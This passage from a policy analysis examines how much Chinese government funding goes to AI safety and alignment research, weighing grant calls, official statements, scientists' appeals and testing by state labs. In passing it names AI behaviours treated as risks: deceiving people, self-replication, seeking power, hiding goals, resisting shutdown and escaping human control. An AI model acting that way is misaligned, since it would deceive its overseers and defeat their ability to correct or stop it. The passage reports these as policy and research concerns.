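One funding call does match a concern in the plan, which repeatedly mentions AI's effect on jobs. In June the NSFC invited proposals on how AI affects the economy and society and how policymakers should respond, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026). This is class 5 work (law, ethics and governance), and the NSFC may have decided on the call independently of the plan.

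Official language became stronger during 2026. In May, the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In July, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control". A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). None of these came with a known research budget. The agent guidelines could still increase spending on safety, but developers would pay for most of it.

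China still has no comprehensive AI law. In March the national legislature promised only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, in almost the same words as the year before.

### What Chinese scientists have asked for

Some of China's best-known scientists want far more money for safety than any official plan has offered. In November 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who later became leading figures in CnAISDA, signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which first met in Britain in October 2023, is also associated with this demand, but Sixth Tone doesn't name the document Yao and Xue signed, so it may have been a separate appeal.

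A third of the earlier estimate of civilian AI research spending would be roughly 6 billion to 19 billion yuan ($810 million to $2.8 billion) a year. Even the lower figure is more than nine times the top of the likely range for classes 1 to 3.

Others suggested smaller shares that same November. Kai-Fu Lee, who had founded an AI company earlier in the year, proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed that 10 percent of capital go to safety. These are different measures, and the cost of meeting Lee's would depend on how much computing the researchers need.

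Later IDAIS statements were less specific about money. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI: copying itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. In Venice that September, they called for global funding of safety research. The group has met five times, most recently in London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

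Fu Jie, a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. He also thought that researchers needed to know that safety work wouldn't hold back their careers. More funding wouldn't necessarily give them that assurance.

### Has there been a major investment?

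Around the start of 2024, Concordia AI judged that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. In its July 2026 report, it counted more papers and research groups, but EconoTimes notes that these figures don't measure funding. Concordia AI also covered safety funding in a newsletter on 15 October 2026, so its view may have changed since 2024.

One way to test each position is to ask whether the same guides and budgets would have appeared if it were false. If the state had made a major investment, there would probably be a dedicated program with its own guide, or at least a large call mainly about safety. The biggest known call with any alignment content offered 35 million yuan for topics ranging from datasets to fake videos. The judgment that the state has not made a major investment still holds for public grants in late 2026. It is less certain for laboratories, because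 a city could give an institute like Beijing-AISI a large budget without issuing a guide.

### Do the words show real commitment?

The most optimistic reading relies on statements by officials and experts. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, a US nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, collects such statements from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists. In a 2023 speech, for example, China's UN ambassador said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI claims that China wants to coordinate with other countries on AI. The memo offers no evidence about spending, and a government could sincerely want a treaty without paying for much research.

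The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode based on a two-week visit, argues against the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. The host attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing and spoke with researchers and company leaders. The increases in institutions and interested people are real, but a visitor can observe them more easily than budgets.

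The grant guides are weak evidence for this position, because most of them would make sense even if nobody in government worried about losing control of AI. In its first alignment topic, the NSFC asked for models that are both less harmful and more effective, which any company selling a chatbot wants. The hallucination task would help scientists who have never thought about AI risk. Stronger evidence would be a state call for research with little commercial or political use, such as detecting models that hide their goals or resist being shut down, but no such national call is known.

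Evidence of a move towards alignment is weaker at the local level. Sixth Tone reported that by early 2024 several local governments had published measures to promote advanced AI, some of which called for research on aligning it with human intentions. But none of the later funding calls examined from Shanghai, Beijing, Fujian and Hunan had a topic clearly about such alignment.

Testing is the best evidence of commitment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests for deception and self-replication are hard to explain as product development or censorship. CAICT has tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. State-backed institutions probably wouldn't have spent staff time on these tests if nobody there took the risks seriously. But the researchers or their directors may have chosen the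 work themselves, so the tests are weaker evidence of the central government's priorities.

### Do development, control and diplomacy come first?

Overall, AI Frontiers judges frontier safety to be a lower priority than AI development and economic growth, though it calls the Shanghai laboratory's tests promising and sees CnAISDA as a possible start to something important.

The guides are good evidence that the government puts development ahead of safety. If the two had equal priority, the megaproject office would be unlikely to set a target of tripling research efficiency for AI agents without also testing whether the agents refuse dangerous requests. The guides are weaker evidence about how much leaders worry about safety, because a government that puts development first can also spend heavily on safety.

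Political control explains the rules for chatbots better than it explains the research grants. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI. Some grants clearly share this aim, such as the 2022 task on tracking who sees "positive energy" content. But in the calls examined earlier, reliability and model security received several times as much money as content control. Control is therefore probably not the main purpose of state research on AI *anquan*, although companies and public testing centers may be doing much of the control work without grants.

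The claim that China's AI safety work is mainly diplomacy fits CnAISDA, which represents China abroad and has no known budget, but it doesn't fit some domestic measures. Concordia AI reported that the government added AI safety to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The government had little diplomatic reason to do that, and even less to write technical guidelines for Chinese developers.

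Sceptics can also point to how rarely Chinese companies publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and these figures don't measure state spending, but they suggest that the government has put little effective pressure on companies to publish.

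### Why money might lag behind words

One explanation is the planning cycle. The 14th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2021, briefly promised to speed up innovation in AI safety technology. MOST's large cyberspace security call, which included a task on assessing algorithms, came about a year later. If the new plan leads to research funding at the same pace, the first calls would appear in 2027. The megaproject's June 2026 call came only three months after the new plan, so officials had probably chosen most of its topics beforehand.

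But the state can move faster. The NSFC's first generative AI call took only about three months from the announcement to the start of the projects. The foundation could have funded work on deception or human oversight just as quickly after any of the signals since July 2024. The planning cycle is therefore a reasonable explanation for delays in the big programs, but not in small grants.

Competition with the United States also draws state money away from alignment and frontier risk. In his 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi stressed self-reliance in chips and basic software, which are both expensive. After American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The two governments agreed that month to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, but neither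 agreed to slow down.

The rivalry may increase spending on security instead. That same month, the minister of state security warned that American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. At the legislative meetings in March, the heads of the security companies 360 and Qi-Anxin had also warned about AI-driven attacks, and one said AI could escape human control. They recommended more AI-based cyber defence, which their companies sell and which would fall outside all five classes.

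A third possibility is that nobody has the job of turning concern into a research program. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that support from leaders achieves little without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow through. It is about the US–China talks, but the same problem could affect grants. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, suggested that China set up an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, possibly modeled on the US institute.

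However, Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science and technology commission, has authority over China's biggest research programs. In January 2025 he compared AI safety to the brakes on a car. He also called unrestrained AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people neglect. He could ask for a national program on alignment even without a testing agency.

There may also be no lag, because officials may think current spending is about right. CAICT acknowledges that future AI could escape human control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. A ministry that agreed would first fund work on unreliable models, data leaks and cyberattacks, which is roughly what the guides show.

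Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers will need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He compares it to climate change, on which he thinks China reached a turning point in the late 2000s. The 2027 guides will be a fair test of whether a similar shift has begun with AI, since officials will by then have had time to design programs under the new five-year plan.
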